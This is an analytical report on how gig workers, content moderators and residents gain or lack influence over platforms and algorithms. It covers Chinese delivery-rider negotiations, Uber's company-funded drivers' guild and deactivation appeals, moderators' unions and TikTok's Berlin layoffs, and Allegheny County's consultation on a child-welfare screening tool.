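Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *算法民主* (葛 and 代, 2026), a study of the Shanghai talks, credits the Party's guidance with bringing scattered riders together and letting them discuss rules before harm occurs. *What Do Unions Do in Gig Work?* (Wang, 2025) gives a more mixed assessment of Shanghai's union federation. Its ties to the state give it leverage over powerful platforms, and it can reach riders who would be hard to organise one by one. But it puts social stability first, few ordinary members take part, and its weak oversight means platforms can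 comply in appearance only.

Wang's account fits the evidence better, because it explains both why the platforms negotiated and why so little is known about how riders came to take part. China Labour Bulletin's earlier report, *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), described the official unions' work in food delivery as stuck in formalism. The federation has done more since then, but riders still cannot threaten to strike if a platform refuses their demands.

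Riders have continued to protest anyway. Human Rights Watch describes a demonstration that began after an image spread online of a rider kneeling before a security guard, begging to be let through in time to meet a deadline. At Meituan's meetings, riders had also raised the problem of getting into housing compounds. The company worked with property managers on a system that lets riders register at the gate in seconds, and 1.6 million riders had used it by the end of 2024.

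### Riders, regulators or competitors?

The end of late fines is hard to attribute to any one of these influences. 裴 reports that riders complained about the fines at a Meituan meeting, that Shanghai's union federation took up the issue, and that the company then promised to replace the fines by the end of 2025. ChinaTravelNews describes the promise as part of Meituan's response to a government campaign on algorithms. Both accounts could be true, since the campaign would have put more pressure on Meituan to agree to the union's request.

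The Ele.me agreements cannot have started the move away from fines for late delivery. When Meituan promised to end them in December 2024, it had already replaced fines with points in 80 cities, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). Later progress is hard to follow because the reported figures differ. In late 2025, Deep News reported that Meituan's trial covered more than 30 cities, while Li reported over 70, though the counts may refer to different kinds of riders. By May 2026, the internet regulator was satisfied that platforms had mostly stopped fining riders for lateness, although JD.com, a newer competitor, was still phasing out its fines.

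Regulators can more plausibly claim credit for another change, to the data used to estimate delivery times. Suppose half the riders obey traffic lights and take 40 minutes, and the other half run them and take 30. An algorithm that learns from the average will estimate 35 minutes, so careful riders will be late and have a reason to run the lights too. If they do, their faster trips will lower the estimate further. According to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), Ele.me removed unusually fast trips and trips involving traffic violations from its data under the guidance of several agencies. It also replaced exact delivery times with time ranges. Li reports that riders' traffic violations and accidents have fallen since the new algorithm was introduced, but gives no figures.

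Competition best explains the insurance payments. JD.com entered the market in February 2025 and offered its employed riders social insurance, which most riders at other companies lacked, according to the Japanese think tank NLI Research Institute (2025). Meituan soon promised coverage for its full-time and regular part-time riders (Song, *JD.com and Meituan to cover gig worker benefits*). Ele.me reached its first agreement after both announcements. Ele.me extended its subsidies nationwide that September, and Meituan announced a nationwide pension subsidy in October.

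Competition can also discourage improvements, because a platform that gives riders more time may lose customers to a faster one. In May 2026 the internet regulator announced that 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments on algorithms, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). But according to a report published alongside 姜 and 甘's article, the regulator also complained that some platforms were changing only what suited them or waiting for others to move first. Negotiating with the whole industry reduces this problem, and by November 2025 the union federation had completed talks with 15 of the 16 platforms it targeted. An independent riders' union would have struggled to get that many companies to negotiate in a single year.

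## What happens when the company funds or selects the workers' body?

Riders in China cannot choose the union that negotiates for them. Uber drivers in New York City did not choose the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents them and has taken money from Uber. Drivers can appeal a deactivation through the Guild to a panel of their peers, which can reverse it, but the Guild also opposed a city law that would have made deactivation harder. Other platforms pick individual drivers or couriers to advise them.

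### The 2016 agreement

Uber announced the guild in May 2016 in partnership with a local branch of the Machinists, a long-established US union. Fortune (2016) reported that the five-year deal would let the city's 35,000 Uber drivers join the guild and discuss problems at monthly meetings. In *David Plouffe remarks on creation of Independent Drivers Guild*, Plouffe promised on Uber's behalf that this would cost drivers nothing.

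According to Weinberg, who drew on Bloomberg Businessweek reporting, Uber funded the guild and the guild promised not to strike. Drivers had not voted for it, and it had no collective agreement with Uber. LaborPress (2016) described the monthly meetings with the company as European-style "Works Councils", but the guild's access to Uber came from a contract with an end date, whereas an elected works council has rights in law.

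Khafagy (2025) reported in *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* that neither Uber nor the guild had disclosed how much Uber had paid the guild. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the guild depends on Uber.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a rival to the guild, had been trying to represent 600 Uber drivers at LaGuardia Airport but backed off after the Machinists began their own drive, according to another Fortune article (2016). Critics suspected that Uber had recognised the guild to prevent stronger organising. The electrical workers' withdrawal fits that suspicion, though it doesn't show what Uber intended.

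### Why US law allows it

If the drivers were employees, Uber could not legally fund the guild in this way. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in how it forms or runs, or support it financially. Congress was responding to "company unions", which employers had set up partly to keep independent unions out. A body that depends on an employer's money is likely to find it hard to oppose that employer, and it can draw away members an independent union needs.

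Besides formal unions, the ban covers any committee that includes employees and exists to deal with the employer over matters such as grievances, pay or working conditions. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against Electromation, an Indiana parts manufacturer that had set up committees of staff and managers to discuss absences, pay and bonuses.

The act excludes independent contractors, on the theory that they run their own businesses. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the rival New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told a city council hearing in 2024 that app drivers have no collective bargaining rights because the board does not consider them employees (summarised in citymeetings.nyc, *Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure*, 2024). The drivers therefore have no right to make Uber bargain, and the act does not protect them against a body that Uber pays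 for. If the law treated them as employees, Uber's payments to the guild could become illegal.

### How a driver appeals a deactivation

Uber and the guild set up the appeal panel in November 2016. The process works as follows:

1. The driver applies to Uber. Everett (2020), in *Driver deactivation review panel*, sets out Uber's rules, which require a New York City licence and trips on a New York City Uber account.
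2. Uber decides whether the case is eligible.
3. The guild can argue for the driver in private, and Uber reviews its decision.
4. If that fails, the case goes to a hearing run by the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation. Drivers can represent themselves or have someone from the guild speak for them.
5. A panel of drivers considers the information from both sides and decides whether the driver gets the account back.

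The panel had five members at its launch, according to Quartz's *Uber drivers fired in New York can now appeal before a panel*. Josh Gold of Uber told the city council that the guild recommends drivers for the panel and Uber can object, though he wasn't sure that it ever had (citymeetings.nyc, *Uber's complaint monitoring and review process*, 2024).

Uber has much more influence over which cases reach the panel. It rejects appeals related to crime on the app, such as theft or reckless driving, and to physical or sexual altercations. Temporary deactivations for low ratings go through a separate process, which involved a course at launch. Uber says most other decisions are eligible, but it makes the final decision in each case. Khafagy describes a wider exclusion that covers any accusation related to "safety".

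These exclusions can shut out the drivers who most need a hearing. One driver said in a survey that he had stopped his car and asked a passenger to vomit outside, and that she then accused him of sexual harassment. If he was telling the truth, a hearing could have helped him, but Uber's rules might well have prevented one. Uber has a strong reason to act quickly on such accusations. In June 2026 it faced 3,571 lawsuits accusing drivers of sexual misconduct, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). Lyft also argues that hearings could make victims relive what happened. The need to act quickly is a reason to suspend a driver during an investigation, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing an appeal afterwards.

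In cases that get through, the panel has more authority than most platform advisory bodies because its members decide the result. However, a hearing, like any individual appeal, does not change the company's rules.

### How successful are appeals?

In October 2025 the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, published an analysis of 341 deactivated drivers whom the Taxi Workers Alliance had surveyed. The guild responded with figures that seemed to contradict it. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* includes both sets of figures.

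| | Survey of deactivated drivers | The guild's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Who it counts | 154 drivers who appealed to Uber and 86 who appealed to Lyft | Cases the guild opened in 2024 |
| How they appealed | Various routes, including contacting the company directly or going through the guild | Through the guild |
| Result | 95% at Uber and 98% at Lyft still locked out | More than 4,000 drivers reinstated, or 90% of cases |

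The guild's figures and the survey's could both be accurate. If the guild's 4,000 reinstatements were 90% of its cases, it opened about 4,440 and failed in about 440. The survey found only about 146 drivers who had appealed to Uber without success, and some of them had never used the guild.

The survey was also likely to over-represent drivers whose appeals had failed. Drivers who are still locked out have more reason to contact a campaigning organisation and answer its questions than those who have gone back to work. The alliance had helped draft the city's deactivation bill, so it had an interest in the result. The survey is good evidence that many experienced drivers lost their accounts and could not get them back, but it cannot establish the failure rate for all appeals.

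The guild's count of 4,000 probably includes many easy cases. Its spokesperson told Wishnia that drivers often lose access over late vehicle inspections or missing licence paperwork and can return once they fix the problem. Some of these drivers would presumably have regained access without the guild. The spokesperson said false accusations are harder to overturn, though evidence such as dashcam footage can help. Uber could not confirm the count and noted that the guild also submits cases more than a year old.

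Uber's own figures support this. The company said that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud or safety. Wishnia puts that at roughly 1,500 people, which would be about 3,000 in a year. The guild is therefore unlikely to have reinstated 4,000 drivers in a year by handling mainly new cases of this kind.

A more useful figure would be the success rate in disputes over alleged misconduct, including cases Uber refused to send to the panel. The guild says every driver whose case went to arbitration returned to work (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*). That record would be more impressive if arbitrators heard hundreds of cases than if they heard only a few strong ones.

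In citymeetings.nyc's *Council members inquire about ongoing charges and current account status* (2024), one driver tells councillors that he never tried the guild because Uber was widely known to fund it. Another, Dennis Addison, says he paid the guild monthly dues for about six months and remained deactivated. Two people's testimony cannot show how common this was, but the first man's suggests that drivers who distrust company funding may not ask the guild for help, even if its advocates do their job well.

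### The guild against the deactivation bill

Wishnia's *NYC Drivers Push for Protections Against App Company 'Deactivation'* describes the bill, Intro 276, which would make Uber and Lyft prove that they had a good reason to deactivate a driver. The companies would have to give 14 days' notice, except for "egregious" misconduct, and explain the reason in writing. They would also have to show that the rule was reasonable and the investigation fair. Drivers could take a dispute to arbitration or to the city's worker protection department.

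The guild opposed the bill in 2024 and still opposed it in 2025. It argued that a weaker process run by the city would replace the one it had negotiated, in which trained advocates speak for drivers. An advocate can matter as much as a right, but Shekar Krishnan, the bill's sponsor, replied that nothing in the bill would stop the guild's process from continuing. The bill would also have covered Lyft drivers and Uber drivers whose appeals the company refuses to hear.

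The guild also claimed that a loophole in the bill would let companies force drivers to give up appeals, but Khafagy reports that his newsroom, Documented, checked the text and found no such provision. The guild's president, Brendan Sexton, said that owners of taxi medallions, the permits for the city's yellow cabs, were behind the bill and wanted deactivated drivers to rent from them. The alliance does represent some medallion owners, but a law that made deactivation harder would tend to leave them with fewer deactivated drivers to rent to.

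The objection about lockouts deserves more weight. In a lockout, a company temporarily stops drivers from logging on, which can help it avoid paying them more under the city's pay formula. The bill treated lockouts as unfair deactivations. The guild warned that this, together with the formula, could force Lyft to cut so many drivers that the company would no longer be viable. Drivers have an interest in keeping a second company to work for.

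Lyft also opposed the bill. Uber did not openly oppose it but wanted to shorten the notice period to three days or less, limit the law to permanent or long-term deactivations, and keep the worker protection department out. The guild therefore opposed the bill more strongly in public than Uber, which had funded the guild.

### The law passes and a judge blocks it

The city council passed the bill 40 to 7 in December 2025, according to amNewYork. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office, and the council overrode the veto in January 2026. The bill became Local Law 52 and is due to take effect on 28 July.

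Uber and Lyft sued in June. They argued that the law violated their rights to due process and free speech and would keep unsafe drivers on the road. They also objected that they would have to tell accused drivers the details of passengers' complaints, and that a lack of notice alone might force them to take back drivers removed since 2019. Uber said in its complaint that more than 12,000 drivers could ask to return (Quartz, 2026).

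In July a federal judge, Gregory Woods, stopped the city from enforcing the law while the case continues. The US Constitution limits how far a law may disrupt existing contracts, and Woods thought the companies would likely show that this law severely disrupts theirs while helping only a narrow class of drivers (Wiessner 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*). The drivers' side could answer that all drivers work under the threat of deactivation, even if few are deactivated in a given year. Unions and workers' rights advocates have asked the appeals court to lift the block (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

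Such laws sometimes survive court challenges. In March 2026 another federal appeals court rejected Uber and Instacart's attempt to block Seattle's law on deactivating delivery workers, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). In a second New York dispute, Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing over a law that would require more transparency when they remove workers, according to Lebowitz's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026).

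### Did Uber's money influence the guild?

Sexton said that the guild's financial relationship with Uber had nothing to do with its opposition to the bill. The guild has taken positions that cost Uber money. It strongly supported the city's 2018 pay rules, which set an expected minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses when drivers were averaging about $11.90, according to OnLabor (2018).

The Independent Drivers Guild has also campaigned over lockouts with a petition, *Sign Here If You Lost Money This Year Because of Lockouts*. The guild blames Uber and Lyft for shutting drivers out, but it addresses the petition to city and state officials. Since Uber blames a city rule for lockouts, the petition is weaker evidence of the guild's independence than its support for minimum pay.

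Even without Uber's money, the guild had a reason to oppose the bill. Its appeal process is one of the main things it offers drivers, who would need it less if they had a legal right to a hearing elsewhere. The guild still depends on Uber for its usefulness, because Uber agreed to the process and could presumably end it. Uber would not have to ask the guild to oppose a law that threatened this arrangement.

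Company money has bought public support more visibly elsewhere. The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Donated to Community Groups* describes an Illinois political committee that had received $1.2 million from Lyft. In October 2020 the committee gave 33 non-profit organisations and business associations between $2,500 and $5,000 each. Within months, four of the recipients had helped found a coalition to keep drivers as independent contractors, and local newspapers had published opinion pieces by these groups.

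The payments may not have changed anyone's mind, because a company can pay to amplify groups that already agree with it. In New Jersey, the head of a community organisation published an article praising app-based work about a month before DoorDash sponsored the organisation's gala. Either way, lawmakers hear the company's argument from people who seem to speak for the workers, and may not know about the money. A Chicago organiser for the Independent Drivers Guild criticised this campaign, which is another reason not to treat the guild as simply Uber's mouthpiece.

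### Advisers whom the company picks

Lyft announced driver councils in 45 US cities in 2019, expanding on a national council. According to Built In's *Post-IPO, Lyft launches driver councils in 45 cities* (2019), applicants needed a rating of at least 4.85 out of 5, the ability to give ten rides a week and a passion for Lyft's "vision". Lyft interviewed the finalists, chose the members and paid them a monthly stipend.

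The national council had discussed tipping, emergency help, ratings protection and tools for drivers with impaired hearing. According to Built In, meetings between Lyft and driver groups led to higher referral bonuses and the end of "Taco Mode", a promotion that let passengers add a stop at a Taco Bell. Drivers presumably liked both changes, but a referral bonus rewards a driver for recruiting someone else and doesn't affect what a trip pays. One early meeting was about recent price cuts, and Built In does not report that Lyft reversed them.

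Uber's equivalent, the Driver Advisory Forum, was in its second year in 2019 and centred on a large annual gathering for swapping ideas and team building. Built In mentions no change to pay or dispatch that came from the forum.

According to DoorDash's *Dasher Community Council*, the food-delivery platform chooses nine couriers for six-month terms on its council from applicants with a rating of at least 4.7, a 95% completion rate and 500 deliveries. They meet DoorDash staff online once a month for up to 90 minutes to discuss the app, new features and public policy affecting couriers. DoorDash says the members help shape the company's future but names no rule on pay or dispatch that has changed because of them.

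The entry rules exclude many of the couriers with the most to complain about. A courier whose rating has fallen after unfair reviews cannot join, nor can one who often abandons orders because of long waits at restaurants. Members also get gift cards and access to higher-paying orders, so they may stop experiencing the app as other couriers do. If DoorDash proposed shorter delivery times, a member who objected would face little formal risk, but her term would end within six months and the company would choose her successor.

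These councils may still be useful for finding faults in an app, but they are a weaker form of representation than the guild, which has its own staff and union backing. They would also be legally risky if the couriers were employees, because a committee that a company sets up to discuss working conditions looks much like those at Electromation.

### Is a funded body better than none?

Supporters of the guild argue that drivers had no realistic alternative in 2016. Most Uber drivers in other US cities had little recourse after a deactivation. In Fortune, one defender of the deal said the law had left both sides only a "narrow path". The Machinists argued that the deal gave organised labour a chance to shape the new economy, according to The Star (2016). A driver who gets his account back within a week can start earning again, and a campaign for better laws would not have restored his income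 that quickly.

A legal right may also achieve little if a company ignores it. California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, requires an appeals process for deactivated drivers. Wallace (2026), in *USA*, reports that Rideshare Drivers United, an organisation of about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had failed to provide one. Uber called the lawsuit a "stunt". The organisation does not want the guild's model, and its *Fired By App* calls for appeals that are not controlled by the companies or by bodies they fund.

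The case for the guild has weakened as drivers have won rights by other means. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance says its complaint led to a state investigation and settlements that included back pay, sick leave and limited deactivation appeals. In Washington State, a company that deactivates a driver must give a written reason and explain that the driver may have a right to appeal with help from a resource centre, according to the state Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

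Massachusetts went further in November 2024, when voters gave rideshare drivers the right to unionise outside the federal law that excludes contractors. If the union and the companies cannot agree within six months, an independent arbitrator helps to set the terms, according to the Machinists' union (IAM). The state certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026, and the Machinists' president joined the celebration, according to the Massachusetts governor's office (2026). The Machinists had accepted a company-funded guild in New York but were now backing a union with a legal right to bargain.

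## What influence have content moderators and data workers gained?

Unlike Uber drivers in New York, who can deal with the company that controls their app, many content moderators work for a contractor that gets its rules, software and targets from a platform such as Facebook or TikTok. Moderators' unions have won recognition at some contractors, and a works council helped TikTok's Berlin staff get severance pay. But no platform appears to have given paid moderators a permanent role in deciding its content rules or how fast they must work.

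### The work and its effects

A content moderator looks at posts that software or users have flagged and decides whether they break the platform's rules. Lynda Ouazar, who did this for TikTok for three years, said she saw content including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). A Berlin moderator told Zimmermann and Davies (2025, *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant*) that she and her colleagues watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, or about one every half minute in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

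Data workers label text, images and video so that AI models can learn from them. Their work overlaps with content moderation, because software that filters out violence has to learn from examples that people have labelled. In Nairobi, staff at the contractor Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Moderators interviewed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* believed that their labels also trained AI, but none had heard this from their employer.

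UNI, an international federation of service workers' unions, surveyed 206 moderators for that report, and about 81% said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, describes post-traumatic stress disorder and drug dependency. Neither study can show how common these conditions are, because people who agree to talk to a union or a labour rights group may be worse off than their colleagues. In a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former moderators. These diagnoses are stronger evidence of harm than the survey or interviews, although the moderators were seeking compensation.

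Some of the harm looks preventable. In UNI's survey, complaints about mental health were half as common among moderators who said they had been trained adequately. Employers who train people well may treat them better in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole difference.

### What a contractor cannot change

The contractor employs the moderators, but UNI Global Union reports that the platform largely decides their training, review policies, tools and performance measures. In UNI's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025), a moderator at the contractor Telus in Türkiye, who appears under a pseudonym, says that when staff complained, managers told them TikTok required these conditions.

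Some platforms provide a tool that blurs disturbing images, but moderators told UNI they often leave it off. With it on, they can't see enough detail to apply the client's labels, and their performance scores fall. At some sites, bonuses for speed and output make up half of a moderator's pay. A works council at the contractor could win moderators the right to blur images, but they would lose money by using it. Fixing that would require lowering the target or simplifying the labels, and the platform usually makes those decisions.

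Other problems are within the contractor's control. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to the one worker he or she considered best at handling it. A moderator in Portugal said some people handled three or four times as much content as others, because the evening shift had more posts and fewer staff. A council could negotiate rotation and fairer shifts without involving the platform. It would have much more trouble resolving the complaint of a moderator in Tunisia, whose daily video target had more than doubled in a year.

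The platform can also move its contract elsewhere. UNI says that workers who raised concerns or tried to organise sometimes heard threats to move the contract to another country. The savings can be large. TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reports that in 2022 some contracted moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 for moderators in the UK. In 2025 Telus cut about 2,000 jobs in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract there. A union at the contractor could bargain over severance, but it was not part of the negotiations between Telus and Meta.

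Many moderators also have personal reasons to keep quiet. A study based on focus groups at Telus and Accenture in Germany and at another contractor in Portugal found that secrecy agreements and migrant visas help protect platforms from accountability, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A moderator whose visa depends on her job could lose her right to stay in the country, and not just a bonus, if she criticises a client's quota.

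### What the unions have obtained

The clearest gain came from Teleperformance, a contractor that employs about 490,000 people. In late 2022 it signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union and promised not to oppose workers who organise. Its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement, and those in Portugal and Kenya are organising with national unions. UNI does not report that the Colombian agreement changed any platform's targets or tools.

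Organising at Telus has been harder. UNI accuses the company of firing union activists who moderated for TikTok in Türkiye. Telus denies this. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation article, the company said a report by Türkiye's labour ministry had found that the dismissals were based on performance and could not conclude that they were related to the union. The ministry did not immediately comment. In Germany, Telus suspended a union member who had spoken to the national parliament about moderators' working conditions, and he returned to work after his union took legal action. Many moderators elsewhere have no such law or union to rely on. In Poland, a former Meta moderator is helping workers form a union.

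In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through contractors voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. The union has given these workers a public voice but does not appear to have won a collective agreement with a platform. Its founders later met data workers and German works council members in Nairobi and drew up joint demands with them, according to SUPERRR's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*.

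Kenya's Data Labelers Association, launched in 2025, represents people who often work as freelancers through online platforms. These workers may not know which AI company will use their labels, so the association struggles even to identify whom to bargain with. It campaigns for better pay and mental health support, but no AI developer is known to have agreed to negotiate with it.

A wider body, the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, was launched in Nairobi in April 2025 to deal with this problem. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators* lists member unions from nine countries: Ghana, Kenya, Türkiye, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines. The alliance wants to bargain with platforms as well as contractors. If its members coordinate, a platform that moves work from Portugal to Colombia may face similar demands from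 moderators there.

In June 2025 the alliance published eight protocols, addressed to companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI (UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025)). The most specific demands are:

- **Exposure.** Moderators would see the most disturbing material for no more than an hour a day and five hours a week.
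- **Speed.** This material would carry no productivity targets, and moderators could appeal against algorithmic decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal.
- **Safety committees.** Workers would elect representatives to joint health and safety committees, which would carry out regular audits.
- **Aftercare.** Counselling would continue for at least two years after a contract ends.
- **Secrecy.** Non-disclosure agreements would no longer cover safety, mental health or working conditions.

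The safety committees would be standing bodies, but a committee at a contractor would face the same limits as a works council there. A platform could solve this by writing the protocols into its contracts, as it now does with targets. According to Gill's *Big Tech moderators unite to fight trauma*, Telus said it already met the demands, and Meta said it conducts audits to check that contractors provide the required support. Neither reply commits a platform to bargaining with moderators, and no platform appears to have adopted the protocols.

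### Can a court make the platform answer?

Lawsuits have sometimes won concessions from platforms that unions could not. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit brought by moderators who worked for its contractors. It also agreed to changes in its moderation tools that a committee at a contractor could only have requested, such as showing videos in black and white and muting them by default.

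The Kenyan case may matter more for determining who has to negotiate. Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023 and laid off its moderators in Nairobi, who sued Sama and Meta. Meta argued that it did not employ them. In an interim ruling in June 2023, a labour court judge found that Meta was their primary employer and Sama merely its agent. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta.

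An interim ruling can be reversed at trial, and this one gave moderators no say over quotas. But if a final judgment also found that Meta was an employer, a Kenyan union would have a much stronger argument that Meta should negotiate with it. Meta could still move the work to a country where courts treat the contractor as the only employer.

### The dispute at TikTok Berlin

TikTok employed its Berlin moderators directly, so they could elect a works council at the company that set their rules. TikTok went to court and blocked their first attempt, because the law required an in-person election and pandemic restrictions made one impossible, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*. A second attempt succeeded in October 2022 with help from the services union ver.di.

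In July 2025 TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) reports that 150 of them were in the Trust and Safety department, which moderated content, and 15 were in the livestreaming division. AI or outside contractors would take over the work. TikTok told Euronews (2025) that it wanted to consolidate the team "into fewer locations" and was discussing the proposal with a works council.

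The works council and the union had different powers. German law required TikTok to negotiate with the council over whether and how to make the cuts, but nobody could impose an agreement. The council had a stronger right over the social plan, which sets out compensation for people who lose their jobs. If the two sides could not agree on a plan, a conciliation board could decide it. The council could therefore delay the cuts and make them more expensive, but could not keep the moderation team in place.

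The council also had co-determination rights over health protection, Berlin's government said in reply to a Green legislator's written questions (Wapler (2025), in *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok*). It could have used these rights to seek limits on how long moderators watched violent videos. But the government also said that platforms are generally free to decide how their content is moderated and who moderates it. It added that the state's workplace safety authority had inspected only one company of this kind in five years, so moderators could not rely on regulators to protect their health in the council's place.

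Ver.di wanted a collective agreement with 12 months' notice and severance worth three years' salary, but TikTok refused to negotiate one, according to WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025). Unlike a works council, a union can call a strike, and ver.di called five one-day strikes and then a four-day strike from 23 September. The slogan was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" Shortly after the first strikes in July, TikTok dismissed a union representative. The European Federation of Journalists, which supports the strikers, calls this retaliation in its article *Germany*.

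TikTok, meanwhile, asked the labour court to set up a conciliation board. The federation saw this as a way to dismiss people without an agreement with ver.di. The board probably had that effect, because TikTok no longer needed the union's consent once the board had settled the social plan.

The dismissals went ahead. Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that an arbitration committee approved payments of at least €17,000 per person, rising with length of service. Workers would get another €3,000 for each child and €5,000 for a disability, plus a bonus if they agreed not to sue. Some people whose residence permits depended on their jobs got longer notice. Ver.di ended its campaign without a collective agreement.

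For a moderator with two children, the minimum comes to €23,000. On an illustrative salary of €40,000 a year, ver.di's demand would have given her €120,000. But German employers do not generally owe severance when they dismiss people for business reasons, so the works council's right to a social plan was still valuable to the moderators. It did not change the decision to replace them. Some of the work went to outside contractors, whose workers cannot vote for TikTok's works council.

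### Further cuts in 2025 and 2026

TikTok had also cut moderation teams of about 300 people in the Netherlands and 300 in London by August 2025, according to Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026). It announced the London cuts shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. On 1 July 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there. The Dublin base once employed about 3,000 people, but earlier layoffs had already shrunk it significantly, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff* (2026).

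The Irish plan affected some of the specialists who write TikTok's content rules, as their union pointed out in an open letter. They influenced policy through their jobs, but they did not represent moderators and could lose that influence if they were dismissed. TikTok announced more Dublin cuts in September and had to consult staff under Irish law, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026). As in Berlin, the law gave employees a formal role only once the company planned to dismiss them.

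TikTok's case for automation is that software already does most of the moderation. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That would leave up to about 5.6 million removals that depended on other methods. These figures also exclude cases in which a moderator decided that a flagged video should stay up.

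UNI argued in 2025 that AI could not replace human judgement and would leave moderators with the harder cases. It may well be right about the harder cases for the moderators who remain, but this has not protected moderators' jobs. Automation could also spare people from watching a great deal of abuse, and the Berlin government considered it one of the best ways to reduce the psychological strain. Moderators might welcome automation if they had a say in which material it handled and what happened to the workers it displaced.

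### Seats for experts and charities

Platforms have been more willing to consult outsiders. Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, and the council grew to about 100 organisations and experts who worked on problems such as harassment, child abuse and suicide. Members volunteered their time and advised Twitter on its products and rules, but could not make decisions.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December, three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying that users were becoming less safe. Four days later, Twitter dissolved the council by email when the remaining members were expecting to meet company representatives. The company said the council was no longer the best way to get outside advice. The council had lasted almost seven years, but it existed only because the company wanted it, so a new owner could end it without a vote or notice period.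 TikTok could not have dissolved its Berlin works council this way, although it could cut most of the jobs of the moderators who had elected it.

While the charities on Twitter's council knew how online abuse affected the people they helped, moderators know things such as which rules are too vague to apply in half a minute and which material a filter regularly misses. Staff surveys and quality audits may not reveal all of this to a platform, because a moderator whose bonus depends on the audits has reason to be careful about what she says. A survey also does not oblige anyone to change a target.

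Reddit's Mod Council may be the closest moderators have come to a formal role in governing a platform. Through it, the company consults some of the volunteers who run its forums about new features and policies. The council is advisory, and its members are not employees or contractors reviewing violent videos. For paid moderators, the nearest equivalents are works councils and safety committees, which deal with working conditions, while the platform sets the content rules. UNI took its examples of good practice from paramedics, police, emergency dispatchers, child protection workers and war reporters. It did not name a platform that had given moderators a permanent role in its policy or safety decisions.

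## Does a legal duty to consult give residents more power than voluntary consultation?

Oakland, California, must by law consult a commission of volunteers before its police can use new surveillance technology. Officials elsewhere have consulted by choice, or only after buying a system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, held meetings about an algorithm that scores families reported for child neglect, and Detroit's council heard residents object to facial recognition that the police already used. Oakland's legal duty has given residents more information, and more say over the rules for each technology, than people had in the other two places. But Oakland's elected council has still approved tools that the commission opposed.

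### Allegheny County's meetings

When someone calls Allegheny County's child welfare hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the family a risk score, which staff consider when deciding whether to investigate. The county, which started using the tool in August 2016, commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations, and described the process as a model of responsible AI governance.

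The county says it made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* compares this statement with the county's process evaluation, which lists those stakeholders as the county's own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The study examined eight documents about the tool, and none of them describes families as participants.

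Some parents may have attended anyway, and the advocacy groups may have spoken for others. But the documents don't record the objection families were most likely to make, that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. Affected families raised it in a 2019 study. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written the report on how the tool was developed, so the objection was not obscure. The county neither accepted nor rejected it in its later documents, including one from 2024. At the meetings, presenters addressed a narrower question by assuring people that the tool used only data the county already held.

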